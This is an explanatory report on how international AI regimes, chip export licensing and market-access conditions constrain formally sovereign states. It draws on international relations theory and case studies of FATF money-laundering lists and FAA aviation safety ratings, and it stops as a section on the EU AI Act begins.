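# Binding power of international AI regimes that leave states formally sovereign

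## What it means for a legally sovereign state to be bound

International AI regimes are the agreements, licensing systems and shared practices through which states influence one another's AI policy. No world legislature can impose such policy, and governments keep the legal right to write their own rules. But they depend on one another for specialised AI chips, the data centres that house them, and customers abroad. A government that controls access to one of these can attach conditions that affect another country's choices about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

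Binding power is the extent to which a regime makes a state act differently from how it otherwise would have. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, similarly defines power as an actor's ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Binding power is hard to measure because no one can observe the policy a state would have had without the regime. Whether a state has signed a treaty does not settle whether the regime binds it.

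### Law without constraint, and constraint without law

Formal sovereignty is a state's legal right to make its own rules and to leave an arrangement, with no outside body able to legislate for it. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the most basic principle of international law is that a state takes on legal duties only by consenting to them. A government that ratifies a treaty is therefore using its sovereignty, and it usually keeps the right to withdraw. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

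*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three dimensions for comparing how legalized international agreements are. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the state, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to its conduct. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what they require or forbid. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The three vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, was moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly denied it legal force.

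Abbott and colleagues define legalization by the features of rules, not by their effects, so that scholars can then ask whether more law brings more compliance. A precise rule can have less effect than a vague one. In their example, people normally drive at 50 miles an hour on a road. An instruction to "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while an exact limit of 55 changes nothing. Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope, whose reply appears in the reader edited by Simmons and Steinberg (2007), *International Law and International Relations*, find the three dimensions too narrow, because law also draws its force from legitimacy, custom and social practice. Their criticism is a good reason not to dismiss a vague declaration on sight. But it concerns what counts as law, and a state can also feel a great deal of pressure from something that nobody would call law.

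Chayes and Chayes report that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the catch quotas that its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. The states' legal obligation and full compliance therefore don't show how much they restrained their whaling.

A state can also be constrained in practice without a treaty. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in the United States (Farrell and Newman, *Weaponized Interdependence*, 2019). European governments protested, and France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The penalties still mattered, largely because of the American position in the global financial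 network. Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligation as different in kind from the pressure of coercion, and on their scheme the US penalties placed no international legal duty on France to isolate Iran. A condition attached to a shipment of chips can likewise put pressure on a state without creating a legal duty.

Stephen Krasner defined a regime in 1982 as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in a given area. The definition, which Simmons and Steinberg reprint, does not mention treaties. For AI, a regime is best understood as a set of rules and practices that shapes what several states do in one field, whether it rests on a treaty, a declaration or one supplier's licences.

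One supplier's export licensing system can count as an international regime, even though it is domestic law and the receiving states never agreed to it. If a dozen governments draft their technology policy with an eye to what a single licensing office will accept, their expectations have converged on that office's rules, although none of them helped to write them. The rules are hard law for the exporter, who faces penalties at home, but they are not law for the buyer's government. A definition that excluded such systems would leave out some of the strongest constraints that states now face in AI.

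### The three levers

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on specified conduct. In AI the benefit is usually access to a market or to computing power, and a licence is the usual legal way to attach terms to computing power.

Market access is the older form of leverage. A government with many rich consumers can require foreign developers to meet its rules or lose the revenue from selling there. This requirement affects companies directly and their home states only indirectly, as when a government copies the foreign rule to spare its own firms two sets of paperwork, or softens a domestic plan that would conflict with it.

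Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A country without enough of it cannot train a frontier model on its own soil, whatever its laws permit. Suppliers can refuse to ship hardware, limit how much they ship, or cut off remote access to machines abroad. A country denied compute in these ways loses capability, which is harder to price than lost revenue and which governments may value well above its price.

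A government can control the supply of chips made by private companies by forbidding their export without a licence. It can then attach conditions to the licence, covering who may use the chips, where they must stay, who may inspect them, and what the host country must do about diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a user the exporting state has barred. US licences for AI chips sent to third countries work this way, and some proposals would go further and certify whole countries for trade in AI. Licensing gives the exporting state leverage only while the good is scarce, because a country that can buy it freely elsewhere has little reason to change its national policy for a licence.

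AI chips are scarce in this sense because several stages of their supply chain depend on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI processors on the open market. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading ones. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few actors control it that they can deny others access. No country is home to all of these companies, so a strategy of denial needs either allies or rules that apply across borders.

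Chips are also only one of the inputs that frontier models need. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) lists the full set as energy, compute, data, talent and capital, and finds that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe hold all of them. He also cites a 2024 United Nations report which found that 118 countries were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Many of those countries need foreign chips, cloud services or models, although their legal commitments alone would suggest that AI regimes leave them almost untouched.

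Stauffacher also separates the slogan "sovereign AI" into distinct kinds of sovereignty, which help describe what a condition reaches. Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over compute, data centres and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content. A condition can tightly constrain one of these and leave the others alone. For example, a country might let foreign inspectors into its data centres and still regulate chatbots as it pleases.

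### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic statement of the idea that trade can give one state power over another. Hirschman studied Germany in the 1930s, which deliberately sought trade dominance over smaller and weaker states, according to an essay in *American Affairs*. The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that the book attracted little attention when it was published but has since become a founding text of geoeconomics. Eichengreen (2026) summarises its central idea, the "influence effect", as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself.

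A buyer can become dependent on a seller without being tricked. Any trade that benefits the buyer gives the seller leverage, because the seller can interrupt it. That leverage grows as the benefit grows and as adjusting to its loss becomes slower and more painful, so generous terms can deepen the dependence. Political scientists call this asymmetric interdependence, in which both sides would lose if the relationship ended, but one would lose more.

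Trade figures alone do not show how dependent a country is on others. Most later work relies on Keohane and Nye's distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and heavily a change abroad imposes costs on a country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after it has changed them. Suppose two countries import the same share of their oil and the price doubles. Both suffer at once, so they are equally sensitive. If one can reopen idle wells within a year and the other has none, only the second is badly vulnerable.

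When shipments of AI chips to a country stop, its sensitivity is the immediate shortage of computing capacity, and its vulnerability is the shortage that remains after it has bought rival chips, rented machines abroad and made do with smaller models or with open ones, which developers publish for anyone to run. A threat gets its force from vulnerability. The corresponding measure for a regime is the exit cost, which is what a state loses by refusing or leaving after it has used the available substitutes.

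*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, used bargaining theory to show that dependence of this kind still does not guarantee the less dependent side influence over the other. Trading economic resources for political concessions works only if it leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. A supplier in a strong position could use its leverage on price, tariffs or investment instead, so it will ask for a policy change only where it wants that more. The buyer will agree only if it prefers making the concession to paying more. A large gap in dependence can therefore last for years without leading to any political concession.

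Hirschman's account, like that of Keohane and Nye, mostly concerns pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman apply the argument to networks, observing that global networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs because newcomers join whatever most others already use. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but states with authority over them can use them for coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this as exploiting a position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

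Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its control of a network hub. Under the panopticon effect, the state gathers information from what passes through the hub. Under the chokepoint effect, it limits or penalises other people's use of the hub. They distinguish both from market power, which comes from the size of an economy, and from bilateral dependence, where a buyer lacks another supplier for some good. The AI levers span these categories. Conditions on market access rely on market size, while chip controls rely on both bilateral dependence and chokepoints. Chip licensing also provides some of the panopticon effect, since applicants have to tell the licensing office who wants how many chips and for what.

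A state that is home to a hub can exploit it only if it also has legal jurisdiction over the companies that run it and domestic institutions suited to the purpose. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, where banks around the world rely on a network called SWIFT, so they could watch the traffic and cut others off as long as they agreed among themselves. In internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but, according to Farrell and Newman, lacked the domestic institutions to make them exclude another state. The size of the US economy does not explain this difference, since it was the same in both cases.

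These scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Keohane and Nye expected asymmetries to shrink as other hubs filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman answer that hub networks reinforce themselves and resist disruption over the short to medium term, though they allow that networks may change in the longer run. They also exclude commodities with many suppliers from their argument. AI offers some support for each side. Advanced chipmaking is extremely concentrated, but Stauffacher notes that capable models are moving from large data centres to local devices, and that both China and Switzerland have released models with open weights, the numerical parameters that let others run and adapt them. Each such substitute makes exit somewhat easier, though none replaces a frontier training cluster.

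### What a good compliance record proves

A state's compliance with a regime does not prove that the regime caused it. A dispute among treaty scholars in the 1990s shows why.

Chayes and Chayes argued that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements and that wilful violation is rare. Officials follow the established rule instead of recalculating costs and benefits each time, because bureaucracies work that way and because fresh decisions take time and resources. Long negotiations also shape treaties to fit the parties' interests, and sometimes change what the parties take their interests to be. When states do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent illustrates the capacity problem. The government emits little of the gas itself, so it has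 to build a domestic system to regulate power stations and drivers, and it may lack the money or expertise. On this view, the remedy is to manage compliance through clearer rules, technical help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

They acknowledged that no statistical test could settle whether states generally comply or comply only when it suits them. In their view, either answer is an assumption that one adopts because it is useful.

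Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that this showed little. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at thirty concerts, finds few everywhere, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but she has missed that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. The right measure is therefore an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

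Several celebrated treaties look shallow by that standard. SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where cooperation did deepen, enforcement also grew stronger. The old trade regime, for example, authorised sanctions only once, whereas the World Trade Organization made authorisation almost automatic.

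Downs and colleagues also gave a reason to expect this pattern. They argued that as a treaty requires deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment for cheating has to grow. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can each gain by cheating on an agreement to lower them. Under the model's assumptions, to sustain a cut of 5 percent, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to suspend cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

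The late Cold War agreements that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals are also awkward for Downs and colleagues, because they were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system, whose behaviour supplies the baseline, was about to disappear, so the true departure from that baseline may have been smaller than it looks. That is plausible, but it also shows how heavily their argument depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe. As rough substitutes, they suggest the state of affairs at signing or the trend in the years before it.

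For AI regimes, the sceptics have the stronger argument on the main point. A government that adopts a supplier's preferred policy may have wanted that policy already, so counting adoptions does not measure how much the regime constrains governments. The managerial school still helps explain failures. If controlled chips leak through a country whose customs service cannot trace them, the cause may be a shortage of inspectors, which threats alone will not fix.

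### A simple test of the threat

Downs and colleagues state the condition for effective enforcement in one line: the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could gain it. Whether the punishment is fair, or matches the harm to others, is beside the point. To apply this to a supplier's conditions one has to allow for three further facts. The supplier may not carry out the threat, the target can find substitutes, and the substitutes get better with time. A state that weighs only these things complies if

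C < p × L × T

C is the total cost to the state of giving up its preferred policy, and p is the chance that the supplier enforces the condition. L is the yearly loss from being cut off, after the state has used any available substitutes, and T is the number of years until it can fully replace the lost access. The exit cost is L × T, and the expected loss is p × L × T.

Suppose a country's access to foreign chips is worth $2 billion a year. If it lost that access, it could replace 40 percent of the value at once from other sources, so its annual loss, L, would be $1.2 billion. Full replacement would take three years. Giving up the policy that the supplier dislikes would cost $1.5 billion in total. If the country puts the chance of enforcement at 0.5, its expected loss from keeping the policy is 0.5 × $1.2 billion × 3 = $1.8 billion. That is more than the cost of giving up the policy, so the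 country complies. If it puts the chance at 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × $1.2 billion × 3 = $1.08 billion, so it keeps the policy. The country is equally dependent on foreign chips in both cases, and the tipping point is a probability of about 0.42.

Replacement time matters as much as credibility. If p is again one half but a rival supplier promises full replacement in two years instead of three, the threat falls to $1.2 billion and is no longer enough. A supplier that often uses its leverage may weaken its own threat in this way, because each use gives buyers a reason to pay for alternatives.

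A supplier's conditions are weaker if it might cut off even a country that complies. A threat works only to the extent that compliance reduces the danger, so p should be the chance of losing access after refusing minus the chance of losing it after complying. Suppose the supplier would cut the country off with probability 0.5 if it refused, and with probability 0.2 even if it complied, perhaps because a new administration might change the rules. The effective p is then 0.3, and the country refuses.

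The formula is a crude instrument. It treats the yearly loss as constant until it suddenly ends, and it assumes that a government can put a money value on a policy, which for matters of security or national pride may be close to meaningless. It also omits several considerations that can decide a real case:

- Reputation. A state may keep a costly promise so that others will trust its next one, or defy a threat so as not to look weak.
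- Domestic politics. The country as a whole may gain from complying while the ministry or industry that would bear the cost has the minister's ear.
- Retaliation. A target that can withhold something in return raises the supplier's costs and lowers the chance of enforcement.
- Repeated dealings. Giving way once may earn better treatment next year, or it may invite a longer list of demands.

These do not all change the sum in the same direction, so no single correction will fix it. The test is most useful for finding which quantity decides a case. For example, two observers who disagree about whether chip licences constrain a government may agree on L and T and differ only over whether the supplier would ever carry out its threat.

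### Four questions and four outcomes

Four questions bring these ideas to bear on an actual regime:

1. Who can withhold what?
2. Which national choice does the condition reach?
3. Did the state act differently because of it?
4. What would refusing or leaving cost?

Asking who can withhold what identifies the lever and the actor with authority over it, which may be a government, a group of governments or a private company under a government's orders. A condition often affects a narrower choice than the headlines suggest. For example, a rule about where chips may go is much narrower than a rule about how a country governs its own AI developers. The loss from refusal covers L and T, and a sound estimate of it has to account for substitutes.

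It is hardest to establish whether the state acted differently, for the reasons Downs and colleagues gave. Useful evidence includes the policy in force before the condition appeared, the direction that policy was already moving, the timing of any change, and what happened in practice after the announcement. The possible answers fall into four groups.

| Outcome | What the state does | Binding power |
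|---|---|---|
| Already wanted the policy | Carries on as it had planned | Little or none |
| Aligned on paper only | Passes a law or signs a statement, while conduct stays the same | Little |
| Changed its conduct | Does something that it would not otherwise have done | Substantial |
| Refused | Keeps its policy and accepts the loss | Not enough to move the policy |

A government can occupy more than one row, since it may change its customs checks in practice but its AI statute only on paper. Alignment can stay on paper because a government never meant to follow through or because it lacks the staff to do so, a distinction Chayes and Chayes emphasized. A state that refuses to change its policy and goes without chips for three years keeps its freedom of choice in law and in practice, but loses much of what it wanted that freedom for.

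## Money-laundering lists and aviation safety ratings

Two older regimes have run long enough to show how states respond when others attach conditions to something they need. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries whose controls it considers weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates how well foreign governments supervise their airlines, and restricts the airlines of those that fall short. Designers of AI regimes often borrow from this pair. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), for example, proposes an AI organisation modelled partly on FATF and on the United Nations aviation agency.

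### How FATF's lists work

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. Its recommendations are not a treaty, and no state has a legal duty to follow them. Governments that follow them criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, make banks identify their customers, and run an office that receives reports of suspicious transactions. Most countries outside FATF belong to regional bodies that have promised to apply the same standards. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse described early coercion behind those promises, with FATF's members expecting other countries to comply with rules those countries had no part in writing.

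Roughly once a decade, experts from other governments and international organisations review a country's laws and then visit to see how it applies them. They grade its compliance with each recommendation and, separately, how effective its system is. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but first gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of FATF officials drafts an action plan in consultation with the government, according to a guide from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). The government commits at a high political level to finishing the plan by a deadline, and FATF puts the country on its grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The government then reports regularly on its progress. Once it completes the plan, inspectors visit to confirm that the reforms will last, and FATF's members decide by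 consensus whether to take the country off the list.

The black list is for countries with more serious failings. At the end of October 2026 it held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks all states to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra scrutiny to Myanmar. The four removals in October cut the grey list from 22 countries and territories to 18.

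Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and FATF does not ask banks to run extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country. Banks often do so anyway because their own regulators fine them for handling dirty money. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need a way to sort customers by risk, and FATF's list is clear, credible and easy to put into a risk model. Some regulators encourage its use. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) tells firms to weigh the grey list in their risk assessments, while acknowledging that FATF itself does not call for enhanced checks.

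Customers in a listed country then face more paperwork, slower payments and higher fees. Some foreign banks also close the accounts through which the country's own banks send money abroad. Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". It also leads banks in the listed country to lobby their government for tighter regulation, which banks seldom do.

Thousands of banks, rather than a single government, each decide how much to restrict business with a listed country. The country therefore cannot buy off one enforcer or wait for an election to replace it, but nobody can easily moderate the punishment either. Morse reports that Vanuatu and Nauru each had a period when no international bank would serve them. FATF has since urged banks not to cut off whole countries, with limited success.

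### Laws adopted after listing

In 2009 about 20 countries had a strong law against financing terrorism, and by 2015 more than 100 did. FATF began its current listing process in February 2010. Morse found that nearly all listed countries adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

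In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. This makes it hard to argue that FATF merely picked governments that were about to act anyway.

The comparison still cannot show how much of the change came from the banks. A listed government has also agreed to an action plan with a deadline, must satisfy inspectors, and usually cannot leave the list until it passes the law. Some governments may have responded mainly to the clear instructions, as Chayes and Chayes would predict. The best evidence for financial pressure is that the countries that complied fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines hardly moved when FATF first grey-listed it, but fell steeply once FATF threatened a harsher listing. The country's remittance industry, which depends on cheap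 transfers from Filipinos abroad, then pressed for reform.

### The financial cost

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81. Because capital also leaves weak economies for many other reasons, the paper had 2,842 candidate control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates. An ordinary regression cannot sensibly handle that many.

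Kida and Paetzold therefore used double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises complexity and so drops variables that add little to the prediction. They ran it once to find the controls that predict capital inflows, and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing with every control that either run had kept. The second run matters because a variable that looks unimportant for inflows can still distort the estimate if it is closely tied to which countries FATF lists.

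Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 percent. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the 7.6 percent shortfall is $1.9 billion per quarter.

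The 7.6 percent estimate depends on the length of the period studied around the listing. Kida and Paetzold's main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the effect shrinks to 4.8 percent, and with four it grows to 8.2 percent, perhaps because a longer period includes other shocks. Listings also make up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, so the estimate is based on few events. Inflows recovered after the initial plunge, so the 7.6 percent loss was not permanent.

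In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. In the same $100 billion economy, that would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Their estimate is lower partly because it measures only the effect of the formal listing and excludes any adjustment banks had already made during the evaluation. They also found that removal from the list restores only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows, probably because banks are slower to rebuild relationships than to end them.

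Other researchers doubt that the lists do much financial damage. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Their doubt is reasonable because a bank can consult many official lists and buy a risk profile of the individual client, which is more informative than the client's nationality.

Governments act on the losses they expect, so binding power depends less on who is right in this dispute than on what finance ministers believe. If they believe that listing will drive capital away, they will push for new laws even if the true loss is modest. That power would weaken if ministers came to share the sceptics' view. The incomplete recovery also weakens the case for reform in a country already on the list, because in the compliance formula a threat counts only to the extent that complying removes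 the loss, and here complying removes perhaps half of it. It does, however, give countries not yet listed a stronger reason to stay off the list.

### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

FATF put Pakistan back on the grey list in June 2018, three years after removing it. The government accepted a 27-point action plan, mostly on terrorist financing, with a deadline of September 2019. The plan required Pakistan to stop people from transferring money without a license and smuggling cash across its borders, freeze the assets of people and groups under UN sanctions, and show that its courts convicted those who funded them.

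Pakistan missed the deadline and passed most of the legislation in 2020. Parliament tightened the anti-terrorism and anti-money-laundering acts and passed a law on legal cooperation with foreign prosecutors. The opposition-controlled Senate rejected some of the bills, so the government called a joint sitting of both houses in September to pass them. In February of that year, a court had convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. The authorities had detained and released him several times before.

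By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 points. FATF then added a second plan of seven points, which focused mainly on money laundering and drew on a separate regional evaluation. It removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022, after inspectors visited. The process took 52 months, compared with the 15 that the first plan had allowed.

Banks and investors could withhold capital, and FATF's demands covered Pakistan's criminal law and its treatment of armed groups that parts of the state had long tolerated. These are unusually sensitive matters for outsiders to influence. Saeed's conviction suggests that Pakistan changed its conduct as well as its laws. The timing fits FATF's demands but doesn't prove that FATF was the cause. Pakistan also took an IMF loan in July 2019, and the IMF wanted progress on the action plan among other reforms. The earlier listing is another reason for caution,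 because whatever Pakistan did to leave the list in 2015 did not keep it off for long.

### Aviation ratings and Mexico's downgrade

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, sets minimum safety standards and audits whether each member state's regulator can uphold them. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but every government controls access to its own airports, and the United States uses that control to enforce ICAO's standards.

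The FAA assesses the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with US carriers. It rates the government, not individual airlines. Category 1 means the authority meets ICAO's standards. Category 2 means it does not, because the country's laws are inadequate or the authority lacks things such as trained staff, proper records or inspection procedures. Because the FAA applies ICAO's standards rather than its own regulations, a government with a poor rating cannot easily complain that the United States is imposing American law.

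The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded the country to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and US airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names and flight codes on Mexican-operated flights. The agency also promised to scrutinize Mexican aircraft arriving in the United States more closely.

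The penalty thus limited growth while air travel was recovering from the pandemic. The rating did not stop US airlines from adding flights to Mexico, so every month in Category 2 gave them a chance to take business from their Mexican competitors. Holmes (2023), in *Mexico’s Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, put the industry's losses at more than $1 billion. He is a fund manager writing for investors, so his figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

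Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023, after almost 28 months. The trade magazine Airways reported that the transport ministry, Congress and the industry had worked together on the improvements, which included better aircraft inspections and better medical checks on pilots. The FAA also sent teams of experts to Mexico several times over the two years, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico had both a strong incentive to improve and a good deal of help, so the case is hard to assign to either side of the old argument about compliance.

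There is fairly strong evidence that the rating changed Mexico's conduct. Mexico had accepted ICAO's standards long before 2021, but that obligation alone had not kept its regulator up to them. It fixed the faults after the United States restricted its airlines. Malaysia also recovered its Category 1 rating, in October 2022, after losing it in 2019. But the FAA had previously downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating that December, so Mexico's earlier repair, like Pakistan's, had not lasted. A regime of this kind may have to keep inspecting indefinitely.

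### What studies of treaties add

Two regimes are a small sample, and designers of AI rules have picked ones that seem to work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much wider comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They reviewed 224 studies on the effects of international treaties and statistically pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

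*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

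The finding on enforcement fits FATF's history quite well. FATF relied on peer review and mutual persuasion for its first eleven years, and strong terrorist-financing laws spread rapidly only after it had set up its present lists. But the comparison is loose, because neither FATF's recommendations nor the FAA's ratings are treaties. The finding may also reflect the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, since states may agree to sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. One result also counts against the importance of enforcement, because measured effects were larger when researchers dated a treaty from its signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes what governments do, before any penalty could apply.

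### Laws that nobody applies, and states that do not yield

FATF can count a country's reforms as a success even when they change little in practice. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, SAMIFIN, reproduces FATF's tally that by October 2024, 85 of the 112 jurisdictions FATF had publicly identified had made the necessary reforms and left the process. Yet two years later FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 percent of the outcomes it had assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

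The two figures show how far a poor country can be from the results the rules are meant to produce. They do not show that the 85 reforms were hollow, because they cover different groups of countries. A small state can copy a model statute in months, but it may need many years to train the investigators and judges who would use it. Morse adds that a country with little financial crime may not need such laws at all. If such a country is listed, it is sensible for it to pass the law and then not use it.

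Nobody knows how much money laundering the regime has prevented, because no one has good data on how much there is. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse finds that they become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She warns that governments may pass such laws when they are also fighting terrorism in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the decline. FATF has tried to shift its focus from laws to results, which get more weight in its new round of evaluations. In October 2024 it also changed its listing criteria to reduce pressure on the poorest countries.

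FATF's pressure has failed in a different way with Iran and North Korea. Since February 2020, FATF has called for countermeasures against Iran, including refusing to let Iranian banks open branches abroad (FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025)). Iran sent FATF five reports in 2024 and 2025, but none showed a material change in its action plan, according to FATF (2026). Iran has lately re-engaged. A notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) repeats FATF's offer to consider suspending the countermeasures if Iran ratifies and implements the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. In October 2026, FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime.

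Iran refused to comply because FATF's countermeasures added little to the damage from American sanctions, which had already cut its banks off from most of the world. Complying would also have required a serious law on terrorist financing, which would have reached the armed groups that Iran supports abroad. North Korea had even less foreign banking to lose, and it has found ways around its exclusion. *FATF Public Statements* (2026), from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), relays FATF's concern that the country's connections to the international financial system have grown. The threat of exclusion works against states that still have access to that system, but it has little force once a state has lost nearly all of it.

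### Which of these conditions AI shares

Mexico changed its conduct in response to a single enforcer, the United States, so a regime can work without the thousands of enforcers that FATF has. Under both FATF's lists and the US aviation safety ratings, enforcement costs the enforcer little. A bank that drops a small, risky country gives up a little profit and avoids a possible fine. Blocking new Mexican flights cost some US airlines joint ticket sales but protected others from competition. Chip controls also need only a few enforcers, but each refused licence can cost an exporter a large sale and give a rival supplier a customer.

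Both regimes also judge conduct that outsiders can check. Evaluators can read a statute and count convictions, and FAA staff can go through a regulator's training records. Some AI conditions can be checked too, such as whether a country has an export control law or whether chips are still in the data centre that ordered them. It is much harder to see what a remote customer is doing with those chips, or whether a developer has tested a model as carefully as it claims. An AI regime that kept to FATF's timetable would also be assessing precautions for models that were no longer in use. FATF evaluates a country about once every ten years and gave Pakistan more than four years to finish its reforms, while AI developers replace their leading models within months.

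Being cut off from AI hardware hurts a country that has no chip industry, at least for now, but the harm may not last as long as the harm from losing a banking connection or an air route. Mexican airlines had no substitute for the US market, and few countries can do without dollar payments. A buyer of AI chips can hope that other suppliers will catch up, and can make do with less hardware as models become cheaper to run.

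The hardest condition to reproduce for AI is the weak bargaining position of most target states. FATF's lists have worked mainly on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. FATF can also press its own members, and Turkey changed its law after FATF threatened to suspend it. But FATF has never listed the United States, although Morse notes that American rules on trusts and real estate have let people hide money there. The United States and China make the most consequential national choices about frontier AI. The record of these two regimes is therefore good evidence that this kind of pressure can influence states that import the technology, but very weak evidence that it could influence the states that lead in it.

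## The European Union's conditions for selling AI models

The European Union (EU) also sets conditions for access to its market, but they apply to companies, whereas the American aviation ratings apply to foreign governments. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the requirements companies must meet to offer AI models in the 27 member states. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the rules for the most capable models mostly cover work done outside Europe.

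### Which companies the law covers

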